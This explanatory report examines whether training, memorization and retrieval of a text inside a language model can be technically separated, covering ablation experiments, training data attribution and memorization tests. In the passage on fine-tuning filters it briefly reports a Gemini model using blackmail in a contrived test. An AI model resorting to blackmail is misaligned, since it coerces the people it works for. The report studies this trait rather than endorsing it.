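# Can the Different Uses of Data Inside an AI Model Be Technically Separated?

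## How a model uses a text, and what separating the uses would mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build these models from very large collections of writing, much of it copied from the web, and many commercial systems also look up documents while they answer. Publishers, authors and legislators have responded with permissions that cover only some of these uses. A newspaper may let an AI company train a model on its articles but not reproduce them, or let the company's chatbot look up its articles but not let the company train on them. Some publishers now attach such terms to their pages in machine-readable form.

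Whether a developer can honour a permission of this kind depends partly on good faith and partly on engineering, because the permitted use and the forbidden one must be separable somewhere in the system. Different pairs of uses can be separated at different places, and some may not be separable at all. This is easiest to see by following a single text. Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article online that begins: "The harbour bridge will close on Monday for eleven months, the city engineer said."

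### From the web page to the weights

A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, downloads the article. The crawler may belong to the AI developer or to a third party such as Common Crawl, which maintains a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers then make further copies as they move the text between storage systems, convert its format and filter the collection. They strip out navigation buttons and "likes" counters, and sometimes lose the author's name in doing so. They delete duplicates and may draw more heavily on sources they favour, such as Wikipedia. At this point the bridge article is still an ordinary file that an engineer can find and remove.

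Software next splits the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model receives text only as tokens. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is meaningless.

Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the training text better. At each position in the article, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training software checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. For an article made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the usual measure of error is the next-token loss:

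L(w) = −(1/(n−1)) · Σₜ log p_w(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), with t running from 1 to n−1

Here w stands for all the weights, and p_w is the probability that the model assigns with those weights. The loss would be zero if the model gave every actual next token a probability of 1. Gradient descent reduces the loss by calculating how it would change if each weight moved slightly, then moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step. In practice each step averages the loss over a batch of documents, so the bridge article and many unrelated texts contribute to the same step.

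A training step on the article makes "eleven" slightly more probable after "will close on Monday for". The same step also strengthens much more general patterns, such as a verb following "will" or newspapers attributing statements to officials. A better prediction lowers the loss whether it comes from grammar, from a fact about the bridge or from the exact wording of the article. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes the scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who write that learned patterns "can be highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between".

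Memorization, at the specific end, means that someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a training text from the model. In a small example, researchers whose work the Office cites tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. Given "Colorless", the model put the probability of "green" at 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. Neither grammar nor meaning would lead anyone to those words, so the model must have learned the sequence itself. Linguists have repeated Chomsky's sentence for decades, though, and a local report that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be memorized.

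Developers usually train a model in a long first phase on bulk text (pre-training) and then on smaller, selected data (fine-tuning). Other companies may then continue the training. Meta published the weights of Llama 3, for example, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. Any effect the bridge article had on the weights therefore passes to people who never had a copy of it.

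### From the weights to an answer

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. When a user asks the system about the reopening date of the harbour bridge, the model reads a text called the context, which contains the question, the operator's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the system has added. The context does not change the weights.

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the context through a stack of layers. The two main kinds are attention layers and feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. At each token, an attention layer scores the earlier tokens for relevance and mixes in information from those that score highest, so the position of "reopen" can receive the information that the question is about a bridge. Each attention layer contains several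 attention heads, which do this in parallel with different scores. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, using the weights and the information that attention layers have moved there.

The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a common hypothesis about this design: attention reads from the context, while feed-forward layers store what training has written into the weights. The survey adds that the division is not exclusive. If it were, separating the uses of a text would be far easier, because reading an article and remembering it would happen in different components.

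The final layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, often at random from the most probable candidates, appends it to the context and runs the network again. This repeated sampling is called generation, and it works the same way whether the useful information came from the weights or the context.

When a model answers from its weights alone, it is using recall. Recall works poorly for the bridge example, because the article may be newer than the model or may have had little effect on its weights. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. The U.S. Copyright Office describes two arrangements. In one, the operator copies documents into a database in advance, as the original RAG system did with a copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word chunks. In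 the other, the system queries an outside source, such as a search engine, when the user asks. Either way, the system selects the passages that best match the question and places them in the context beside it. The bridge article then influences the answer through the attention layers, without changing the weights.

### Three senses of "separable"

Two uses are separable by stage when they happen at different steps of the system, so that an operator can run one step without the other. Training on the bridge article and retrieving it are the clearest example, because a developer can leave the article out of every training set and still let the system retrieve it. Similarly, the U.S. Copyright Office says that the different uses of a work during development and deployment need separate consideration when judging fair use, the main American defence to a claim of copyright infringement.

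The separation by stage can fail, however. Many chat systems keep a history of the conversation, which may include retrieved text, and OpenAI has stated that it uses ChatGPT conversations for further training unless the user opts out. An article that entered a system only through retrieval could therefore be used in a later training run. Some newer designs also change the model's parameters while it is in use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including Titans and end-to-end test-time training, and notes that updates on several timescales blur the boundary between training and use. In such a system, reading the article could itself train the model on it.

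Two uses are separable by mechanism when they depend on different parts of the network, so that disabling one does little harm to the other. The experiments below show that copying a retrieved passage word for word and restating its meaning come close to being separable in this way in some models.

Two uses are separable by output when we can tell them apart from the system's visible answers, whatever happens inside it. For example, quoting one sentence of the bridge article and reproducing all of it involve the same steps and the same layers, but a filter that counts copied words can allow the short quotation and block the full copy.

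Uses that can be separated in one of these senses may be inseparable in another. Training on the article and memorizing it cannot be separated by stage, because the same gradient steps do both and the developer has no memorizing step to skip. They can be separated fairly well by output, because a filter can compare each answer with the newspaper's archive and withhold long matches. However, any memorized text stays in the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. Recall and retrieval can be separated by stage but often not by output. If the developer has trained on the article and the system also retrieves it, the reply that the bridge will be shut for eleven months looks the same whichever route supplied the fact. A newspaper that had allowed retrieval but refused training could not tell from that reply whether the developer had respected its refusal.

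### Testing for separate mechanisms

To show that two abilities depend on different parts of a network, researchers have to intervene on it. The standard method, borrowed from the study of brain damage, is to switch off part of the network (ablation) and see which abilities suffer. If disabling part A harms ability 1 but spares ability 2, the result is a single dissociation. If, in addition, disabling part B harms ability 2 but spares ability 1, the two results together form a double dissociation.

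A single dissociation proves less because the harmed ability may be the more demanding one. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) makes this point about patients, and it also applies to language models. Suppose a model reproduces each token of a memorized 100-token paragraph correctly 99% of the time, independently of the rest, so that it gets the whole paragraph right in about 37% of attempts. If an ablation does general damage that lowers the figure for each token to 95%, the model gets the whole paragraph right in only about 0.6% of attempts, while its summary of the same paragraph might read much as before. An experimenter would see verbatim recall fail and summarizing survive, although the ablation had damaged nothing specific to recall.

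A double dissociation excludes that explanation. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this by assuming that a single underlying quantity p, such as the network's general health, drives both abilities, and that neither ability gets worse as p rises. If ability 1 scores lower under condition 1 than under condition 2, then p must be lower under condition 1. If ability 2 scores higher under condition 1 than under condition 2, then p must be higher under condition 1. Since p cannot be both lower and higher under condition 1, a single quantity of this kind cannot account for the results.

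A double dissociation does not establish that the network contains two separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without strongly separate components. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, cite an early case from 1993, in which graded damage to a small network produced a double dissociation. They also caution that ablation puts a network into states that never occurred in training, so the result is a stress test and may misrepresent what the disabled part normally does.

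One experiment bears on the idea that attention layers read and feed-forward layers store. Researchers zeroed out weights in five models of about a billion weights each and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms like those of patients with language disorders. Damage to feed-forward layers made the outputs vaguer and more likely to drift from the prompt, while damage to attention layers disproportionately impaired fluency and word forms. These differences were reliable but modest, and at least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. In a model of about seven billion weights, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Both kinds of layer evidently contribute to most of what a model does, so disabling one kind would not remove only the model's memory.

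Studying smaller parts of a model can give clearer results. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models of roughly seven to eight billion weights for the attention heads that copy text from the context. They ranked the heads in two ways, by how much each raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence and by how much it raised the probability of a later piece of a multi-token word such as "waxwing". The two rankings had few top heads in common. The researchers then ablated the top heads from each ranking, replacing their activity with its average over unrelated documents, and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform.

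In Llama-2-7b, disabling the attention heads that copy whole words impaired the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but left surface-level copying intact. Disabling the heads that copy single tokens had the reverse effect (a double dissociation), destroying the model's ability to copy nonsense but sparing tasks that depend on meaning. With 32 of the token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

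For the bridge article, this suggests that an operator could change a model's internals to make it less likely to quote what it retrieves. Disabling the token-copying heads would weaken quotation without ruling it out, because the model could still copy lists of ordinary English words through either route when the other was ablated. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The experiment tested only copying from the context, so it does not show whether a separate mechanism reproduces text memorized in the weights.

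The parts in such a test can also be subspaces, which are combinations of neurons that together carry one function even though each neuron also serves others. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for subspaces by rotating or otherwise linearly transforming a layer's activity. They then set one block of the new coordinates to zero and transformed the result back. In small recurrent networks with tanh activation functions, trained on cognitive tasks, ablating individual neurons gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. Ablating rotated subspaces gave 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation gave 0.47. A failure to find specialized neurons is therefore weak evidence that two uses share a mechanism. For large pretrained language models, Saha and colleagues relied chiefly on a less direct measure, checking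 whether a sentence's nearest neighbours shared its meaning in one subspace and its grammar in the other.

### What an enforceable restriction needs

Separating the uses inside the system helps the newspaper only if someone can use that separation to enforce a restriction. Enforcement requires an act that both sides can define, a point where someone can block it, and a way to check that the block worked.

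Computer-security researchers reached similar requirements for data in general. Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, in *On Obligations*, studied conditions that apply after an owner hands over data, such as a ban on redistribution. The owner may be unable to observe what the recipient does. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguished actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, where a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on what it observes.

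"Do not retrieve this article" does well on all three criteria. Retrieval is a request to a known address or a lookup in a known database, and the operator can block it there. The newspaper can check its own server logs, although these will miss a copy that the system fetches from somewhere else. "Do not train on this article" names an equally clear act, and the developer can easily block it by removing the file during curation. But compliance is hard to check, because normally only the developer can see the training set.

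The instruction "Do not memorize this article" raises a problem earlier, because the parties first have to agree how long and how exact a copy must be to count as memorized. The developer can make memorization less likely by removing duplicates from the training data, but there is no separate memorization step to block. The developer can then only test the finished model and filter its answers or train it again.

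Where blocking a use is impossible, or nobody outside the developer can confirm it, a weaker form of enforcement is still possible. Hilty (2007) distinguishes control mechanisms, which make a violation impossible, from observation mechanisms, which detect a violation so that it can be penalized. A newspaper that licenses its archive for retrieval only could write an observation mechanism into the contract by including a right to inspect the developer's dataset records and damages if the bridge article turns up in them.

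## Training: can one document's effect on the weights be traced?

If an inspection finds the bridge article in a developer's dataset records, the newspaper knows that the developer trained on it, but not whether the article made any difference to the model. Researchers in training data attribution study this kind of question by looking for the training examples responsible for something a model does. Developers could use the answers to trace unwanted behavior to its source or to choose better data, and some researchers have suggested paying the owners of training text according to what each text contributed. Determining from outside whether a developer used a text at all is a separate problem with its own tests.

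### Leaving one document out

The usual definition of influence compares two training runs. A developer trains a model on the whole collection and measures some behaviour, such as the loss on the sentence "The harbour bridge will close for eleven months". The developer then removes the bridge article, trains again from the same starting point and repeats the measurement. The difference between the two measurements is the article's leave-one-out influence on that behaviour. An article's influence depends on the behaviour measured, so it may be large for a question about the bridge and zero for a question about chemistry.

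Measuring this for every document would take as many training runs as there are documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few data points can sway a result, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the estimate in this form:

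f(w₋ᵢ) − f(w) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here w stands for the trained weights, w₋ᵢ for the weights that training would have produced without example i, N for the number of training examples and f for the behaviour. If f is the loss on the bridge sentence, a positive result means that the model would predict the sentence worse without example i.

The factor gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, which gradient descent uses during training, and q is the gradient of the behaviour f. When the two gradients are similar, weight changes that improve the prediction of the article also tend to improve the prediction of the bridge sentence.

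H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, sits between them. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. At the end of an ideal training run, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing one example upsets this balance, and the weights settle at a new point. With a single weight, the shift would be gᵢ/(N·H), so the weight barely moves if the loss curves sharply (large H) but can move a long way if the curve is shallow. The inverse Hessian makes the same correction for all the weights together. Differential privacy is a family of training methods that cap how far any one example can change the model, rather than estimating its influence afterwards.

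### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that the training loss curves upward in every direction and that training has reached the minimum. Large networks rarely meet either condition. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that a network's loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and that developers usually stop training before it has converged. The standard fixes make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight in training, not as direct predictions of what retraining without the sentence would produce.

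The Hessian is also far too large to compute. The models that Dai and colleagues trained have about 67 million weights, which is small by current standards, yet a full Hessian for one of them would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Practical methods approximate the Hessian or omit it. GradSim ignores curvature and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar estimates the curvature in blocks from the gradients themselves. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices, and it is also a tool for editing memorized text out of a model.

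Even a perfect estimate of one document's effect might not hold if the training were repeated. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same stretch of training from the same weights, with the same data in the same order, and got different results. They attribute this to the way training spreads its work across many processors. The effect of one article among millions could easily be smaller than that variation.

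Some newer methods estimate an example's effect by following the training run step by step, so they do not need the run to have converged. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked these estimates against real retraining by leaving an example out of the step where it appeared and rerunning everything after it. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but developers almost always use AdamW, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each weight and carries momentum over from earlier steps. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text, correcting this mismatch raised the rank correlation with the true influences from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested (1 would mean an identical ordering, 0 an unrelated one). For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, the corrected method's correlation still ranged from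 0.28 to 0.67 depending on the learning rate, a routine training setting. Both tests used small models.

### Ten copies of one story

The leave-one-out definition has another problem that better approximations can't fix. Suppose a news agency sends out the bridge story and ten local papers print it almost word for word. With invented numbers, a model trained on none of the ten articles gives the correct answer, eleven months, a probability of 2%. A model trained on any nine of them gives it 94%, and a model trained on all ten gives it 95%. Removing any one article lowers the probability by only one percentage point, so each article's influence is close to zero. Removing all ten lowers it by 93 points. The ten individual influences add up to 10 points, so the other 83 points are not attributed to any article.

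Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, state the general rule that the scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of the group. A near-zero score means that the article was redundant given everything else in the collection. It does not mean that the model learned nothing from the article, let alone that the developer did not use it. The score also depends on what other owners do. If nine of the newspapers withdrew their articles, the influence of the tenth newspaper's article would jump, even though its text had not changed.

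Repeating a fact across documents also makes those documents harder for gradient methods to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. In one task, the documents described made-up functions that always return the same value, and each attribution method had to find the documents behind a given answer. The gradient method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact had fifty differently worded documents. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

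Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. The gradient of the ordinary next-token loss contains the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct token. Once the model is 99% sure of "eleven", the article's gradient at that word shrinks to almost nothing, and the article's less informative words dominate the score. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1−p)], whose gradient lacks that factor, and averaged only the scores of the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, a plain comparison of gradients found all of the right documents, up from 1%, in a hard test with fifty documents per fact and decoys that imitated the question.

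They then tested the methods on an existing benchmark of real-world facts by deleting the documents each method ranked highest and retraining. The largest deletion lowered factual accuracy by 40% when TRAK chose the documents using the new loss, compared with 8% using the old one. The new loss makes the methods much better at finding the fifty documents that jointly taught a fact. But removing just one of the fifty would still change very little, so a high score under the new loss no longer estimates leave-one-out influence.

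### How often influential documents contain what the model learned

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three attribution methods, GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC, on models trained from scratch, which is closer to how developers build models. They chose a target property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and removed the sentences that contained it from the corpus. They then trained one model on the full corpus and one on the remainder. If only the full-corpus model learned the property, the removed sentences had evidently taught it, and a sound method should rank them among the most influential. The experiments used GPT-2-type models with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

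On average, the scores favoured the target sentences, but the highest-ranked sentences were a mix of target and non-target sentences. For phrases such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%. Results were worst for facts as a group, with at most 35% on a corpus of openly licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest.

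Many of the other high-ranking sentences had some bearing on the target. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names involved, for instance Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. The researchers attributed this to a normalization step that gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. They trained each model only once, and the models were small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to commercial systems.

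A high influence score also does not reliably predict the effect of deleting an example. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting the top or bottom 2.5% of examples, or doubling their weight, had unstable effects across four models and sometimes pushed the behaviour the wrong way. Rewriting the responses in the same examples shifted the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did, so the scores had found examples that mattered to the behaviour. Dai and colleagues did get large and consistent effects when they deleted a similar share of a corpus and then trained from scratch. A likely reason is that a fine-tuned model gets much of its behaviour from pre-training.

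### Keyword search against gradients

Attribution methods sometimes perform worse than BM25, a decades-old formula for keyword search. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with a query, gives extra credit for rare words, and uses no information about the model. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues taught a model a set of simple facts in 2022 and found that BM25 was better than a gradient method at locating the sentences the facts had come from. In 2025, TrackStar's developers found that their method also trailed BM25 at retrieving text that states a fact. Another 2025 study applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion weights, and the documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

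Influence functions came out ahead on other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues argue that nobody could explain the conflicting results because the benchmarks differed in training corpus, query wording and task at once. When they varied one property at a time, repetition and decoys hurt the gradient methods, while the number of facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout because each invented function had a name that occurred nowhere else.

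This explains the failures of gradient methods better than those of BM25, but Sindlinger and colleagues ran experiments that help explain BM25's. They ranked documents by comparing each one's score for a correct statement, such as "Paris is in France", with its score for a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". Only the country differs, so BM25 gave much the same score to any sentence that mentioned France, and it did worse than the gradient methods on facts. On reflexive pronouns, where the word that differs is the evidence, BM25 was right every time. Keyword search does well when the query contains a distinctive word that the source documents share, so an evaluator's choice of queries can largely determine which method does best.

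Even when BM25 performs best, it only finds documents that support an answer, whether or not they affected the model. Matlin and colleagues distinguish this corroboration from contribution, meaning how the training data shaped the behaviour. The distinction matters because models can also learn things from documents that don't state them.

### Learning from documents that do not state the fact

Dai and colleagues used influence scores to look for indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack a grammatical construction but help the model learn it. They studied fifteen constructions in models trained on English Wikipedia. One test was whether the model preferred "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". For each construction, they deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained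 the model from scratch. Accuracy fell in every case, by a median of about 12 percentage points more than after deleting random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

Deleting the indirect evidence for one construction mainly harmed that construction, lowering performance on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. For the five constructions common enough to compare, deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the construction did less harm than deleting the indirect evidence. Someone trying to keep an ability out of a model by removing its obvious examples would therefore have left the more important evidence in place.

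Facts are more tied to particular texts than grammar is, but a model can still learn a fact after the sentences that state it are deleted. Nadkarni and colleagues worked with OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They took facts that the model had learned during one stretch of training, replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both names in the fact (up to 4.7% of the documents), and retrained. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but this meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents. Documents from earlier in training may have already stated some of the facts, so the experiment probably overstates how much the model inferred.

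Sindlinger and colleagues avoided that problem by filtering the whole corpus. They removed sentences that paired the two names in a fact and, for less common names, every sentence that mentioned even one of them. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on openly licensed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. These net figures understate the effect of filtering, because the filtered models also got some new answers right. For example, a model could get the capital of the Czech Republic right once "Warsaw" was no longer a tempting wrong answer. On the openly licensed text, the full model knew roughly 113 of 601 supported facts, and the filtered model lost 52 of those. Some of the others may have survived because the filter missed an unusual name for a person or place, and some because a model can often guess a plausible answer from related facts.

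A model could also, in principle, recover a fact deleted from its training data in one language by carrying it over from another, but one small model did this for few facts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed selected facts. When they removed only the sentences containing both names in a fact, the remaining text still had enough evidence for the model to learn it. When they removed every sentence mentioning the subject, the model carried few of its English facts over into Persian.

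Even if the newspaper's bridge article is excluded from training, the model can learn of the closure from the council's notice, a bus company's revised timetable, a forum thread full of complaints, or a blog post on another subject that mentions it in passing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can also learn whole abilities from short stretches inside documents, so filters that work on whole documents must discard a good deal of harmless text to catch those stretches.

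Behaviours from fine-tuning can be even harder to trace to particular documents. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses written by another model, called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering such data for unwanted traits often works surprisingly poorly. Engels and Nanda studied traits of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the current date and the use of blackmail in a contrived test. For both of these traits, they found small sets of prompts that they could drop from the training data without removing the trait. When a different teacher answered the same prompts, the trait went away. They could not identify which features of the data had transmitted it.

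Filtering can nonetheless keep a subject out of a model when it covers the subject broadly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models of 6.9 billion weights whose developers filtered out text bearing on biological threats before training. The models lacked that knowledge, showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and resisted relearning it from up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use the information when someone placed it in the context. A topic filter works because it removes relevant text regardless of who owns it, whereas a newspaper can withdraw only its own articles. Withdrawal may be enough to keep an exclusive investigation out of a model until other outlets report the findings.

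### Paying owners by contribution

A scheme that paid owners in proportion to influence would first have to define influence. Matlin and colleagues distinguish removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mixture, and an estimate for one of these does not determine the others. In the example of the ten papers, a fee based on leave-one-out influence would pay for 10 points of the 93-point effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint earnings, would average each article's effect over every order in which a developer might add the ten, giving each paper credit for 9.3 points. But an exact calculation needs training runs on many subsets of the data, and any website that copied the story would become an eleventh claimant and take a share from the other ten.

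The choice of attribution method would also affect how much each owner is paid. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods of the same type, such as those that use gradients, agreed moderately in their scores. Agreement between types was low and varied with the task. Two people acting in good faith could therefore divide the same fund quite differently, and a developer free to pick the method could favour some owners over others.

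Errors in the scores would become errors in the payments. A scheme based on the K-FAC scores for Wikipedia facts would have paid for datelines such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could make compensation unfair, and Yu and colleagues urge caution about using document-level scores for copyright and credit. Even an accurate method would credit many sentences that only helped the model with its grammar, and a licensing scheme would still have to decide whether the owners of those sentences deserve a share of the revenue from news answers.

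A licence also has to price future use of the data. Data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it, as Matlin and colleagues note, so a score for last year's model is a poor guide to the same archive's value to the next one. They add that a past contribution to a model never amounts to permission to train on contested data.

Group tests are more defensible than scores for single articles. A developer could train a small model with and without a publisher's entire archive, repeat both runs several times to average out the noise, and pay according to the difference. This would require at least one extra set of runs per publisher, and the result would still depend on how much of the archive other outlets had duplicated. A flat fee per article trained on avoids the measurement, because the developer can calculate what it owes from its dataset records. But it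 pays as much for the tenth reprint of the bridge story as for an investigation that nobody else has published.

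## What counts as memorizing a text

A model can recite a document that had almost no influence on it. Removing any one of the ten newspapers' copies of the bridge story from the training data changes the model little, but having ten copies makes the model more likely to reproduce the story word for word. A newspaper that allowed training but prohibited memorization would care about the reproduction, not the influence score. To enforce its terms, it would need a definition of memorization that both sides could test.

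### The four parts of the definition

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorization for lawyers, following common usage in machine learning. Under this definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

Defining memorized text as text that is "possible to reconstruct from the model" makes memorization a property of the weights. Even if nobody has ever prompted the model for a text, it counts as memorized if any method could extract it, including one nobody has tried yet. Tests can therefore prove that a model memorized a text, but not that it didn't.

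"Near-exact" allows for small differences. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed GPT-4 reproducing hundreds of words of an investigation into the taxi industry, with small errors such as "its yellow cabs" for "its signature yellow cabs". Cooper and Grimmelmann set no numerical tolerance, because a sensible one would differ between text, images and music. They ask only that people apply their chosen tolerance consistently.

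"A substantial portion" rules out trivial overlaps. Machine-learning researchers often test for overlaps of 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Courts do not use a fixed word count. One American court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the film's copyright, while another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was not copyrightable.

Memorization differs from other learning in that the model can reproduce a specific piece of its training data. Given the name Ann Graham Lotz, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a grainy but unmistakable copy of one photograph in its training set, so it had memorized the photograph. Asked for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 drew a recognizable Vader in a scene that no training image showed, combining what it had learned about Vader's appearance with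 other things it had learned. Pictures like this might still raise copyright questions, but they aren't evidence of memorization.

Several related terms describe how a copy comes out of a model. Regurgitation is the output of a near-exact copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user deliberately causes. Reconstruction is recovering the copy by any method, including examining the weights without prompting the model. Memorization happens during training, but regurgitation and extraction happen when someone uses the trained model, so a filter can prevent them without changing what the model has memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which stores complete scans but always withholds one page in ten from users.

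OpenAI replied to the *Times* that the newspaper had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article if you measure it in the right way and translate the result. He is partly right, because when the prompt supplies the text, the output is no evidence that the model memorized it. A model told to repeat "cat" a thousand times will do so without having memorized anything. But the *Times* supplied only the opening of each article, from a sentence to several paragraphs, so the hundreds of words that followed could not have come from the prompt.

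### The probability of the next 50 tokens

In the usual test, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Most have used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token, so each passage gets a single yes or no.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that this test misses memorized text. In one example, the model Pythia 12B reproduced 36 tokens correctly and then ranked the true next token second. Greedy decoding took the top-ranked token and never returned to the passage. With random sampling, the same model produced all 50 tokens correctly 16.2% of the time.

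Their measure, probabilistic extraction, replaces the yes or no with the probability that the model produces the exact continuation. For a passage z with tokens z₁ to z₁₀₀, this is

p_z = ∏ₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), with t running from 51 to 100

Researchers can calculate p_z without sampling. They run the true passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. On average, a user needs 1/p_z attempts to get the passage. To have a probability q of seeing it at least once, the user needs at least log(1 − q) / log(1 − p_z) attempts.

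Multiplying 50 probabilities makes small differences between tokens very large. The table assumes that every token in the continuation has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts needed | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.52% | 194 | 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |

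A model that guesses each token correctly half the time predicts ordinary prose very well, but it would almost never produce a particular 50-token passage by luck. Researchers commonly count a passage as extracted when p_z, the probability that the model generates it, is at least 0.1%. For a 50-token passage, that requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Hayes and colleagues declined to recommend one threshold for every purpose. At 0.1%, extracting a passage takes about a thousand attempts on average, which might be enough protection for a stock phrase but not for a credit card number, because a thief can test each number the model produces.

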